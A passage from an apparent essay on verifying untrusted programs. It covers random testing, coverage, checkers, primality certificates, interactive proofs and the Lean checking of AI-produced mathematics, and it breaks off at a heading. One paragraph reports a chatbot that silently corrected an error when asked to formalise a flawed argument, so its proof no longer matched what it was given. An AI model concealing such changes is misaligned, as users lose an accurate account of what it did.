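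One extra instruction can destroy the guarantee. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) mentions a branch that runs only if a certain variable equals 780234. A program with such a branch can be wrong on that one value and right on all others. Ordinary processor arithmetic also weakens the guarantee. A 64-bit register keeps only the remainder after division by 2^64, so x^64 becomes zero for every even x. A program whose output is off by x^64, which takes only six multiplications to compute, is therefore right on half of its inputs. The primality program contains shifts and comparisons, so its recipient can't use this method.

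### What coverage measures

For code with branches, a tool can record which parts run during each test. Testers call this *coverage*. Its clearest use is showing what the tests missed. If a fifth of the instructions never run during a million tests, the tests provide no evidence about that fifth. If somebody used a plain comparison to plant an exception for a single number, the exception would show up as an instruction that never runs, but so would harmless code that no input can reach.

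Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, calculate how many random tests it takes before coverage stops growing. They divide the code into n blocks, each of which may run in every test, in no test or in some tests. This gives 3^n possible patterns, and the union bound from the previous section then requires

(n ln 3 + ln(1/δ))/ε

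tests. Their example is a program that takes the lengths of three sides and reports what kind of triangle they form. It has 16 blocks, so with ε and δ both at 10% it needs 199 tests. One block can never run, because an earlier check already rejects impossible triangles. When Walkinshaw and colleagues ran 199 tests with sides from 1 to 10, the block for equilateral triangles first ran on test 112, and the unreachable block was the only one that never did.

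The theorem limits the chance that the next test breaks the pattern, for example by running a block for the first time. From this, Walkinshaw and colleagues expect 199 tests to cover all but 10% of the code that tests of this kind can reach. That doesn't follow, because an input that turns up once in a million tests might run half of the program. In the triangle example, if the sides range from 1 to 100, only one test in 10,000 produces an equilateral triangle. The formula still gives 199 tests, which leaves a 98% chance that the equilateral block never runs.

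Walkinshaw and colleagues acknowledge that rare conditions can make the bound unreliable, but their experiments suggest that this seldom matters in ordinary code. They calculated the bound for 7,198 classes (units of code) from open-source Java projects, then ran that many tests and twice that many. The experiment crashed or ran out of time on 335 classes. Among the rest, doubling the tests added more than ten percentage points of coverage in only 22. They also planted small artificial bugs, and doubling the tests changed the share detected by more than ten percentage points in only 27 classes. This is encouraging, although doubling the tests would rarely reveal code that runs once in a million.

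Tests with full coverage can also miss a serious bug. The flawed Fermat test from the earlier sections handles 2 as a special case and runs the same short calculation on every other input. Three runs, on 2, another prime and a composite, execute practically every instruction, yet the program reports 119 million composites as prime. The mistake is in the mathematics, which coverage doesn't measure.

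### The chance that the next input does something new

A tester can also use the coverage record to estimate how much the tests have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate how many individuals in a forest belong to species they haven't found yet. In his version each input is an individual, and its species is the path it takes through the code, together with whether the program crashes. If f₁ is the number of paths that exactly one of n inputs has taken, the chance that the next input takes a new path is about

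f₁/n.

This is the *Good–Turing estimator*. When we set aside one of the n inputs at random, its path is new compared with the others if no other input took it. This is true of f₁ of the n inputs, so the probability of a new path is f₁/n.

Böhme tested libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, with a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates inputs automatically. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the library had not crashed, but 447 paths had appeared only once. The chance of a new path on the next input was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours the chance had fallen to 8 in 10 million, and Böhme suggests that a tester should probably stop then.

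If a crash always counts as a new path, the chance of a first crash can't exceed the chance of a new path. Böhme therefore offers the estimate as a limit on the remaining risk. The limit is rather weak, because if the inputs were independent, the rule of three would put the crash probability after 12 hours below about 5 in 100 million, 150 times lower than the estimate. The inputs weren't quite independent, because the fuzzer builds new ones from earlier ones that reached new paths. The estimate seems more useful for judging when the tests have stopped revealing anything new.

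In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme answers an objection that John Rushby raised in 1992. An engineer can test a bridge at a few critical points because it behaves continuously, while a program may treat neighbouring inputs in completely different ways. Böhme correctly replies that the statistical estimates don't assume continuity. They only require future inputs to come from the same source as the tests. He concedes that it is easy to write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but says typical programs don't look like that. This is reasonable for an image library but less reassuring for a 2,000-bit program from a stranger, which may not be typical.

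*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) points out that how often a fuzzer triggers a bug depends on how the fuzzer generates inputs, so that frequency can't be used to estimate how often users will trigger the bug.

Analysing code also takes time that the tester could spend on more runs. Böhme and Paul compared random testing with an ideal method that analyses the program to avoid ever testing two inputs of the same kind. They measured progress by the share x of all inputs that belong to a kind already tested. Random testing reaches a given x sooner on average if the ideal method takes more than 1/(ex(1 − x)) times as long per test, where e is about 2.718. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the tester wants to cover 90% of inputs, the ideal method has to take less than 41 milliseconds per test. For 99.9%, the limit is 3.7 seconds,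 so slow analysis makes more sense when the user needs very high reliability.

### Proving part of the program and sampling the rest

Ray and Thakkar combine the two approaches in a tool called DiSE. It estimates how often a program fails and spends its time on whichever method promises more, proof or random runs. It works as follows:

1. DiSE starts with all inputs in a single region, runs the program on a few random ones and records which branches they take.
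2. It asks a *solver*, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, whether any input in the region could take a different path, and whether every run along this path gets the same verdict. If the solver proves that the whole region behaves alike, DiSE closes it and never needs to sample it again.
3. If the region stays open, DiSE can split it along a condition in the program's own code, such as x < 50, or draw more random inputs from inside it. It chooses the action that reduces the remaining error most for its cost.
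4. It stops when the remaining error is small enough for the user.

That remaining error has two parts. In regions that DiSE has sampled but not closed, the failure rate has a confidence interval. Multiplying half the width of each interval by the region's share of the operational distribution, and adding up the results, gives the sampled part. The unresolved part is the total share of regions that DiSE has neither sampled nor closed, since anything could happen there. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated failure rate is off by no more than

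sampled error + unresolved error.

More runs reduce the sampled error but never eliminate it. A successful proof eliminates a region's error completely.

Ray and Thakkar's example is a simplified safety monitor that takes a whole number x, where small numbers are much more common than large ones. If x is below 50, it always returns "safe". Otherwise it evaluates a complicated condition and may fail. A solver can't handle the condition, so proof alone never finishes. Random testing is inefficient because only about one input in 175 is 50 or more, and the rest can't trigger the fault. DiSE needs one call to the solver to prove that inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the total, can't fail. It then samples only from 50 upwards, where each run is about 175 times as informative. To support a limit of one failure in a million at 95% confidence, a tester would need 3.0 million clean runs without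 using the source code, but only about 17,000 with DiSE.

DiSE's measured results are more mixed. On a program that classifies server loads, DiSE needed about 520 runs to determine whether the rate of heavy loads exceeded a given threshold, even when the threshold was extremely close to the true rate. When the gap was 0.05 percentage points or less, 200,000 runs of plain sampling were not enough. On 126 programs from a software-verification competition, Ray and Thakkar found the exact rate for 59 with DiSE, 51 with proof alone and none with sampling. But DiSE gave a narrower interval than plain sampling on only 64 of the 126, and sampling did better on the other 62. Sampling also tends to take less computation when the event being measured happens more than about 1% of the time.

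Calculation reduces the number of test runs needed more than experiments do. Establishing a limit of one failure in a billion takes three billion clean runs. If a solver could prove the program right on all but a thousandth of the inputs, three million runs would be enough, and if it could do so on all but a millionth, 3,000 would be enough. These figures assume that the tester knows the operational distribution exactly.

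The primality program would gain very little. DiSE's solver treats numbers as ordinary integers and can't handle shifts or arithmetic that wraps around at 2^64, so every region that depends on them stays unproved. A better solver might not help much either. Suppose the code began by trying the divisors 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the solver proved the program correct on all their multiples. About 23% of the numbers would remain, so the recipient would still need about that share of the original tests.

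### Estimating accuracy from the weights

A trained neural network has few branches to split along, and its behaviour comes from a very large number of small multiplications. ARC still hopes to calculate such a network's failure rate, relying on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. The conjecture is roughly that, for every type of network, some method can use the weights and a short explanation of their structure to estimate the average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. The method may run the network on some inputs, but it may not assume that the rest behave the same way.

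ARC illustrates the potential gain with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and the three are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Observing it directly would take about 10^18 samples, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million. This saving depends on knowing from the algorithm's structure that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the estimate would be a trillion times too low. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed how easily an assumption of independence can fail.

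Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, have achieved the goal for one kind of network. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, each unit's average, how pairs of units vary together, and further quantities that measure departures from a bell curve. It then estimates the average output without running the network on any input. They prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, the method is faster than sampling by a factor that grows with the number of units per layer. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more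 than 100, and its advantage was greatest for rare events.

But the weights in these networks were random, so the networks had not learned anything. Training creates structure that the method doesn't account for, and estimating the output of trained networks in general remains an open problem. ARC has started a public contest to improve the estimates, also for random networks. Estimating how a model will behave in real use also requires observing its users because, as ARC concedes, nobody can deduce from the model's weights how often people will ask it for homework help.

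ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how far researchers are from explaining trained networks. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights that perform simple tasks. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list.

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | What ARC has explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | everything |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | more or less everything |
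| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | some of the units |

When the list has two numbers, the network only has to point to the smaller one. ARC divided the possible pairs into six regions. Within each region, the network multiplies each number by a fixed factor and subtracts one result from the other. In four regions, the relative size of the factors guarantees the right answer. In the other two, the factors are equal to within about one part in 2,048, so the network is wrong only if the two numbers are almost the same. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to estimate the accuracy as precisely.

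For the network with 32 weights, ARC's calculation is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC has so far been unable to match sampling for the network with 432 weights. It worked out what five of that network's 16 hidden units do, such as keeping track of the largest number so far, but most of the others have too many connections to separate. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling can. A computer can quickly measure the accuracy to within about 0.4 percentage points by testing the network on 10,000 random lists. At 32 bits per weight, the largest network that ARC more or less understands is 1,024 bits long, about half the length of the primality program.

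### Limits on what anyone can learn from code

These difficulties come partly from immature tools, but some obstacles are permanent. Without a runtime bound, no general method can determine whether a program is correct. For any program Q, we can write a new program that first runs Q and then tests whether its input is prime by trial division. The new program is correct exactly when Q stops. A method for determining every program's correctness would therefore also determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result by proving that no method can decide any property of what programs compute, except properties that all programs have or that none has (*Rice's theorem*).

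The runtime bound removes this obstacle, because the tester can try every input of a given size, but it is unclear whether there is always a much faster way. A tool can translate any program with a runtime bound into a circuit of logic gates, then add gates that compare its output with the specification and produce a 1 if it is wrong. The program is correct if no input makes the circuit produce a 1. Checking this for circuits in general is *coNP-complete*, so a fast method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that researchers have failed to solve efficiently for decades. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. A single bad input proves that a program is wrong, but nobody knows how to give a similarly short proof for every correct program.

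These theorems are about programs in general. They don't imply that any particular program is hard to check, and solvers often succeed on large pieces of real software. In the worst case, a program is wrong on one secret n-bit input and right on all others, and a tester who draws inputs at random needs about 2^n tests on average to find that input. If the code openly compares its input with the secret one, a reader or a solver can find the secret input at once. But cryptographic results indicate that having the code may not help if somebody has deliberately hidden the exception. ARC hopes to avoid this problem for neural networks by recording structure as training creates it, but this doesn't help someone who receives only the finished program.

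### A test that everybody can read and nobody can prove

Even a well-understood program may not have been proved correct. The *Baillie–PSW* primality test, which Robert Baillie, Carl Pomerance, John Selfridge and Samuel Wagstaff described in 1980, consists of two short calculations. One is a stricter version of the Fermat test to base 2. The other, a Lucas test, makes a similar check using a sequence related to the Fibonacci numbers. The program answers "prime" only if the number passes both. Its code is public, and its running time grows only moderately with the number of digits, so it can handle numbers with hundreds of digits almost instantly. Mathematicians understand both calculations and know that neither ever rejects a prime, but they can't prove that every composite fails at least one of them.

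Below 2^64, they don't need such a proof. Since the test never rejects a prime, any mistake must be a composite that passes the Fermat part. Jan Feitsma compiled a list of all the composites below 2^64 that pass the ordinary Fermat test to base 2, about 119 million numbers, and none of them passes the Baillie–PSW test. At a millisecond per number, checking the whole list takes 33 hours, while checking every 64-bit number would take 585 million years. This reduction is due mostly to number theory, which narrowed the search to this list and made it possible to compile the list. If the recipient could show that the 2,000-bit program carries out this test correctly, they would have established claim A without any further runs.

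Nobody has found a composite above 2^64 that passes the test, but Pomerance argued in 1984 that there are infinitely many. He described a way of choosing primes so that a product of them passes both halves of the test if it leaves the right remainders when divided by certain large numbers. There are so many of these products that some must satisfy every condition if their remainders are spread about as evenly as random numbers would be. Nobody has proved that the remainders are spread this way, and the argument doesn't produce a counterexample, but many mathematicians find it convincing. Even if he is right, failures are probably so rare that a user who tests random 200-digit numbers will never see one.

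## Checking each answer instead of trusting the program

A user who can check every answer doesn't need to know how often the program fails. Splitting a large number into its factors can take years, but multiplying the factors back together takes a moment, so it doesn't matter whether they came from a good program or a lucky guess. If the check is reliable and every answer has to pass it, the user won't accept a wrong answer, and the failure rate affects only how often they get no usable answer.

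### Freivalds's test

The schoolbook method of multiplying two matrices (square tables of numbers) with n rows each takes n³ multiplications. In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the result in a small multiple of n² steps.

Suppose a program has to multiply A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program returns C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). A checker tosses a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones. It then computes A(Br) and compares it with Cr. If C is correct, the two always match.

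| Random r | B times r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | match |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | match |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error found |

If C has a wrong entry in some column, switching that column's coin between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides in the row of that entry. The difference can't be zero both times, so at least half of the possible coin tosses reveal the error. A wrong matrix of any size therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and k rounds with probability at most 2^−k.

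For matrices with 1,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes at most three million. Twenty rounds take at most 60 million and let a wrong product through less than one time in a million. Someone checking a million products should use 40 rounds for each, which keeps the chance of accepting even one wrong product below one in a million.

The probability comes from the checker's coin tosses, not from the choice of inputs, so the tester does not need to know the distribution of inputs in operation. Even an opponent who picks the worst possible matrices gains no advantage, as long as the checker tosses its coins after the program's answer is fixed. Unlike polynomial identity testing, the method requires no knowledge of the program's code.

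### What a program checker guarantees

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined what a checker should do for any problem. Their *program checker* receives a program, an input x and a number k, and may run the program on x and on any other inputs it chooses. It has to meet two conditions:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts its answer for x with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.
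- If the program is wrong on x, the checker reports a fault with probability at least 1 − 2^−k.

If the program is right on x but wrong somewhere else, the checker may either accept the answer or report a fault. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that this answer is right, but it is no evidence about the next one. A reported fault means the program is almost certainly wrong somewhere, though perhaps not on x.

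One of their examples concerns networks of dots joined by lines. The program has to determine whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the labels on the dots. Suppose it answers that they are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the labels of the chosen network, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If the networks really are different, a correct program will answer "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, the shuffled network gives no clue about the coin, so the program can only guess, and its guesses will all be right in k rounds with probability 2^−k. (When the program answers that G and H are the same, the checker uses further runs to work out which dots correspond, then compares the lines one by one.)

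A program might correctly answer that G and H are different but then fail to recognise a shuffled copy of G. The checker would report a fault even though the original answer was correct.

Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work, not counting the runs of the program, to take much less time than solving the problem. This rules out a checker that solves the problem again and might repeat the program's mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's student programs repeated one another's. A checker without enough time to solve the problem has to work in some other way.

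### Repairing a program that is usually right

For some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on all of them. Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed this in 1990 for *linear* functions, meaning those where f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Suppose a program P is meant to multiply numbers from 0 to 999 by 7, with all arithmetic keeping only the last three digits. We can test it without an oracle by picking x and y at random and checking whether P(x) + P(y) = P(x + y). If this equation fails for a share δ of all pairs, and δ is below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on all but at most 2δ of the inputs. By the formula for clean runs, 598 random pairs without a mismatch give 95% confidence that δ is at most 0.5%, and therefore that P agrees with a linear function on at least 99% of inputs.

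A program that multiplies by 8 would also pass this test. The tester can rule that out by checking that P(r + 1) − P(r) is 7 for a few random values of r. Together, the two steps make up a *self-test*.

The next step is *self-correction*. Suppose P returns 36 for the input 5, when the answer should be 35. Instead of running P on 5, the user picks a random number r, say 20, and calculates

P(5 + r) − P(r) = P(25) − P(20) = 175 − 140 = 35.

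Taken separately, r and 5 + r are each equally likely to be any number in the range, so if P is wrong on at most 1% of inputs, both runs are right with probability at least 98%. Repeating this with nine random values of r and taking the most common result gives the wrong answer less than one time in two million. This holds for every input, including those on which P always fails.

The method turns a program with a low failure rate on evenly drawn inputs (claim B) into a procedure that is almost certain to be right on any input. It works even when a user's inputs look nothing like the tests, because the program is only run on random numbers. But the answer for one input must follow from the answers for random others. Matrix multiplication and polynomials have this property. For primality, nobody knows how to work out whether a number such as 101 is prime from whether a few random numbers are.

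### Certificates for "composite" and "prime"

A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate with each answer, so that a simple checker can confirm the answer without running the algorithm again. If the answer is "composite", the certificate can be two factors, such as 7 and 13 for 91. A failed Fermat test also proves that a number is composite, even when nobody can find a factor. For example, dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves a remainder of 64, but the remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime.

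It is less obvious how to prove that a number has no factors. In 1975, Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate. For 101, it consists of the number 2 and the prime factors of 100, which are 2 and 5. The checker divides three powers of 2 by 101 and looks at the remainders:

- 2^100 leaves 1.
- 2^50 leaves 100. (The exponent is 100/2.)
- 2^20 leaves 95. (The exponent is 100/5.)

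The first line is the Fermat test, which 341 also passes. The other two lines show that no smaller power of 2 leaves a remainder of 1. The smallest exponent that gives 1 must divide 100, and every divisor of 100 except 100 itself also divides 50 or 20. The first 100 powers of 2 therefore leave 100 different remainders, and none of these can share a factor with 101, or the sequence would never return to 1. Only 100 remainders are possible apart from 0, so these include every number from 1 to 100, and no number from 2 to 100 divides 101.

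The certificate also has to prove that 5 is prime, in the same way, using the factors of 4. For a 64-bit prime, the chain contains fewer than 64 odd primes, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second. No such certificate exists for 341, so a user who requires one can't be misled by a program that relies on the Fermat test alone.

The 2,000-bit program returns only one word, so its recipient has to get the certificates from another program, which needn't be trustworthy either. That second program mainly has to factor n − 1, which is quick for 64-bit numbers but may be impossible for 200-digit ones. Other certificates, based on elliptic curves, work for primes with thousands of digits. Once the recipient has a supply of certificates, the mysterious program's answer does little more than suggest which kind to look for.

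SAT solvers, which look for values that make a logical formula true, routinely produce certificates. If a solver finds such values, anyone can substitute them into the formula. If there are none, the solver can output a long list of small steps that a simple program verifies one at a time. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to settle whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825. The search took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof is about 200 terabytes long. People can trust the result without reading the proof, as long as the checker's few pages of code are correct and the formula given to the solver expresses the colouring problem.

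### Checking a long computation

Many computations have no known short certificate. *Interactive proofs*, which theorists introduced in 1985, replace the certificate with a series of questions. A powerful computer, the *prover*, gives a result, and a much weaker one, the *verifier*, checks it by sending questions based on random numbers that the prover can't predict.

Suppose someone with enormous computing power has run the primality program on all 2^64 numbers and reports no failures. Let F be a function of a number's 64 bits that equals 1 if the program fails on that number and 0 otherwise. Reporting no failures then means claiming that F adds up to zero over all 2^64 inputs. The recipient can check this claim with the *sumcheck protocol* of 1990, provided that F can be written as a polynomial, so that it also has values for inputs other than 0 and 1.

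1. The prover sends a polynomial s in one variable, supposedly the sum of F over every bit except the first. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) equals the claimed total.
2. The verifier picks a random number r from a large field and asks the prover to justify the value s(r), which is a sum over only 63 bits.
3. They repeat this for each remaining bit. At the end, the verifier calculates F once, at the random point they have reached, and compares the result with the prover's last value.

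If the claimed total is false, the correct polynomial s would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one. As in polynomial identity testing, a false polynomial of degree d matches the true one at a random point with probability at most d/q, where q is the size of the field. A false total therefore passes all 64 rounds with probability at most 64d/q. With d = 10 and q = 2^127 − 1, this is less than one in 10^35.

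A program of a million steps would have an enormous degree if it were written as a polynomial in its input bits alone. Practical protocols keep the degree low by adding variables for the intermediate results. These variables in effect form a table with one row for each step, so setting the table's size requires a bound on the program's runtime. The prover's work grows at least in proportion to the number of rows, while in the best protocols the verifier's work grows with little more than its base-2 logarithm, which is about 20 for a million steps.

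The prover in this example would need hundreds of millions of years of processor time. In practice, people prove single runs, for instance when a company rents computing power from a stranger, and even then producing the proof usually takes far longer than the run. Such a proof shows that this code produced this output from this input. If the code contains the flawed Fermat test and wrongly returns "prime" for 341, the proof will confirm only that the code returned that answer. It protects the user against broken hardware and dishonest operators, but not against mistakes in the algorithm.

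### AI-written mathematics

Mathematical proofs are a prominent current example of checking an opaque algorithm's output. Lean is a programming language in which a small program, the *kernel*, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The result of this check doesn't depend on who or what found the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, Lean versions of "many" of the proofs. The manuscripts cover 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000, so it claimed some progress on roughly 9% of them. This low rate has no bearing on an answer that comes with a valid proof, though it would be a dreadful record for a program whose every output people had to trust.

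Only about 42% of OpenAI's results had a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and his co-authors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave a similar figure in late November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results without a Lean proof, and checking those by hand is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field,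 and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Even the manuscripts that come with Lean code need checking. In a blog post of 12 November, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard added that OpenAI had never claimed otherwise.

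Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions he proposed for any result described as "checked in Lean". Is the formal statement the right one? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Computers can do most of the checking for the last three, but the first needs someone who understands the problem.

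The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the primes are distributed, was an unusually easy case for the first question. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge didn't write the formal statement, a single line that was already in Mathlib, the standard library of Lean mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in print more than a year before the proof. *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mint, 2026) reported that two organisations that look after Lean and Mathlib certified both the statement and the proof a day after its release. No human could read the proof, but one of the kernels checked it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads.

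Bugs in Lean are the remaining worry. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another, because the versions are written in different languages. This is the independence assumption that failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so on its own the argument is weaker than it sounds. The formal proofs that two of the checkers can't accept an incorrect proof are more reassuring.

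For the Yang–Mills problem, the first question is much harder. The problem asks for a rigorous foundation for the equations physicists use to describe most of the fundamental forces, and for a proof that the resulting theory has no massless particles. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of the first part. Five outside physicists spent about two weeks on it and concluded that the million lines of Lean code correspond to the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official problem description explicitly excludes unless other properties are also proved. This dispute is about the specification, not an error in the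 proof, so no kernel can settle it.

A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a false argument for a true statement about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1. The argument used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of the correct (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot fixed the error without saying so and returned a valid proof. They found similar mismatches between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires five.

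Bastounis and his co-authors don't say that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters a great deal to a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper, because nobody has checked that step.

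### Where no cheap check exists

For many tasks, people can quickly check only part of what they want from an answer. A delivery company can confirm in seconds that a route visits all 100 addresses and is 412 kilometres long, but in general nobody knows a quick way to confirm that no shorter route exists. The company can still compare the route with the one it uses now, which may be all it needs.

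A forecast can be checked only after the decision that depends on it. A farmer deciding today whether to harvest can't wait for tomorrow's weather, although that weather will still add to the forecaster's track record. A single probability can't be checked even afterwards, since a dry day is compatible with a 70% chance of rain. Advice is also hard to check, because a patient who chooses surgery never finds out what would have happened without it, and people may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

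Engineers can often easily check a design for faults they already know about. They can calculate the load on a bridge or simulate an earthquake, and a computer can verify the calculations. But corrosion may take 30 years to appear, and a drug's side effects may show up only after thousands of people have taken it. A user who waits for these results may have to do without the design for decades.

Sometimes the only available check is to do the task again, with a second program or a human expert. This takes about as much work as the task itself. Few users can do that for every output, so they check a random sample and are again estimating a failure rate.

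## Telling a bug from correct but strange behaviour

A user who checks only a sample of outputs will sometimes notice one that looks wrong for no clear reason. Suppose the recipient runs the primality program on consecutive numbers, starting just above 18,361,375,334,787,046,697, and it answers "composite" 1,549 times in a row. Every answer is right, but the program seems stuck because primes of this size are about 44 apart on average. This is the longest run of composites between two primes below 2^64, and trial division confirms it in under an hour.

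Many programs have no check as convenient as trial division, so their users have to judge from indirect evidence whether a strange output comes from a bug or is correct but unexpected.

### The odds of a bug

The judgement depends on how often the program fails, how often a failure looks this strange and how often a correct output does. Bayes' rule combines these figures into the odds of a bug:

P(bug)/P(correct) × P(this strange | bug)/P(this strange | correct),

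where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose bugs affect one output in 1,000, half of the faulty outputs look this strange, and one correct output in 10,000 does. The first fraction is 1/999 and the second is 5,000, so the odds are about 5 to 1 for a bug. Ten million outputs would include 10,000 faulty ones, 5,000 of them this strange, and about 1,000 correct ones that look just as strange.

The other 5,000 failures look perfectly ordinary. When a program calls 341 prime, hardly anyone will notice.

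The odds depend heavily on all three figures. If one correct output in 1,000 looked this strange, the odds would be 2 to 1 that the result was genuine. If bugs affected only one output in a million, they would be about 200 to 1. So the better a program has done in fresh tests, the more seriously its users should take an output that surprises them.

If someone writes a second program from the specification, without looking at the first, and it gives the same strange output, that output is more likely to be correct. How much more likely depends on how often the second program would share the first one's bug. If it would do so one time in 100, only 50 of the 5,000 strange failures would pass this check, along with nearly all of the 1,000 correct outputs, so the odds that the output is correct would be about 20 to 1. If it would share the bug one time in five, the odds would only be even. Knight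 and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can share failures much more often than chance would suggest.

### A pattern that breaks at the eighth step

In 2001, the mathematicians David and Jonathan Borwein presented a series of integrals whose values look like a software fault. They use the function sinc(x), which is sin(x)/x, or 1 when x is zero. Its integral from zero to infinity is π/2. Multiplying the function by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13), leaves the integral at π/2 each time, giving seven identical results. Including sinc(x/15) as well makes the result fall short of π/2 by about 2.3 × 10^−11, according to *The Borwein integrals* (2024).

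Anyone who saw a computer produce this would suspect a rounding error. Futility Closet's *Breakdown* (2018) quotes the engineer Hanspeter Schmid, who writes that a researcher checking the integrals with computer algebra software concluded that the software had a bug. In Chalkdust's *Borwein integrals*, the Borweins found the shortfall themselves and it went to the software company as a bug report, though some people say that Borwein knew the answer and sent it as a joke. The shortfall is mathematically correct, although the story of how it was reported is uncertain.

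*When random walkers help solving intriguing integrals* (2019) explains the break with a random walk. A walker starts at zero on a line and takes one random step of up to 1 in either direction, one of up to 1/3, one of up to 1/5 and so on. The integral is proportional to how likely the walker is to finish at zero. The order of the steps makes no difference, so the longest can come last. If the shorter steps have left the walker within 1 of zero, the last step is equally likely to end at any point within reach, including zero, so the chance of finishing at zero is the same from anywhere in that range.

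The result can therefore change only if the shorter steps can take the walker more than 1 from zero. The steps through 1/13 total at most 0.955. Adding 1/15 raises that maximum to 1.022, so about one walker in 68 billion ends up too far out to get back, and the integral drops by the same proportion.

According to *The Borwein integrals*, the shortfall keeps growing as factors are added but never exceeds about 0.0000352. Assuming that the pattern lasts forever is therefore accurate enough for most engineering purposes, but it would be wrong to state it as a theorem. *Surprising Sinc Sums and Integrals* (Baillie, Borwein and Borwein, 2007) offers such examples partly as a warning against extrapolating from patterns that look compelling at the start.

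### Two strange moves

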